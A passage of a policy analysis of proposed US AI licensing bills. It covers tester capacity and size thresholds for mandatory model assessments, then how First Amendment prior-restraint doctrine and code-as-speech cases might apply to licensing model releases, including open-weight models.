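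GAO would have to study the market every year and report on how many organizations had licences, whether they had enough capacity, what kept new ones out and how independent they were. The first report would be due a year after the bill became law, before any developer would have to hire an organization, although the newsletter Amuse on X calls the study "useful and late". The newsletter's other suggestions are good. It proposes that the law require published waiting times, and that Congress consider letting a developer take valid test results from one assessor to another, so that changing assessors does not mean repeating a year of work.

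A shortage of private testers would matter more under the MONITOR Act than under the FRONTIER Act, which lets a developer release a model while its assessor is still busy. If the law requires approval before release and the approval depends on a private test, any wait for a tester delays the release by the same amount of time.

Some people suspect that large companies want that, because they can more easily wait. OpenAI openly called for licensing of powerful models several years ago, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and Amuse on X cites a newspaper report that OpenAI's lobbyists supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. But the suspicion is hard to sustain because, under the bill's size limits, OpenAI would need a licensed tester and a laboratory with 12 engineers would not.

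The size limits create the opposite problem, because a developer that had spent $9 billion on AI over three years would not need a verification organization, however dangerous its models were. Although spending is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford testing, it is a poor way to decide which models need it. Congress could require an assessment of any model that performed as well as those of the very large developers, and pay for the assessment if the company was small.

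### Licensing and free speech

The First Amendment makes licensing harder for AI than for aircraft or medicines. The Supreme Court is very suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that prevent speech instead of punishing it afterwards. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), it refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. If releasing a model is speech, a law requiring a license first may be a prior restraint.

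The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption software. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision has no binding force. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, but said judges should also consider what the code can do.

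A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but found that the order was aimed at its function. Supporters of licensing can likewise argue that refusing to approve a model because it can shut down a power station is aimed at what the model does. A court should strike down a refusal based on the model's criticism of the president, because that would be censorship.

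The distinction is less clear when the words themselves are dangerous, as with instructions for making a virus. Courts have occasionally allowed restraints on such information. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

It is also uncertain whether a model's answers are anyone's speech. Developers choose how a model should respond, much as an editor chooses what to print, but they do not write or read each answer. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech. Even if the answers have no speaker, users may have a right to receive them.

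A licensing law would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it followed *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films. The Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and must quickly approve a film or go to court, and that the court must decide promptly. The safeguards can be less strict when a licensing law does not depend on the content of speech, but officials still need clear standards, and courts must be able to review their decisions.

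Anthropic's draft comes closest to the *Freedman* rules, because the government would have to convince a judge before stopping a model. The FRONTIER Act's narrow definition of danger would help it, but the bill also bars ordinary court review of provisional orders for up to 45 days. Its exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the emergency powers, so the government might argue that a challenge to a particular order has to wait. Congress could avoid this dispute by letting a judge hear any free-speech claim immediately. The MONITOR Act carries the greatest legal risk, because it would require approval for every covered release, including those that nobody thought dangerous.

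Open-weight models are the hardest case because both the developer's free-speech argument against licensing and the government's safety argument for it are strongest there. Releasing such a model means putting a file online for anyone to study, copy and change, which is much more like publishing than running a service on a company's own computers is.
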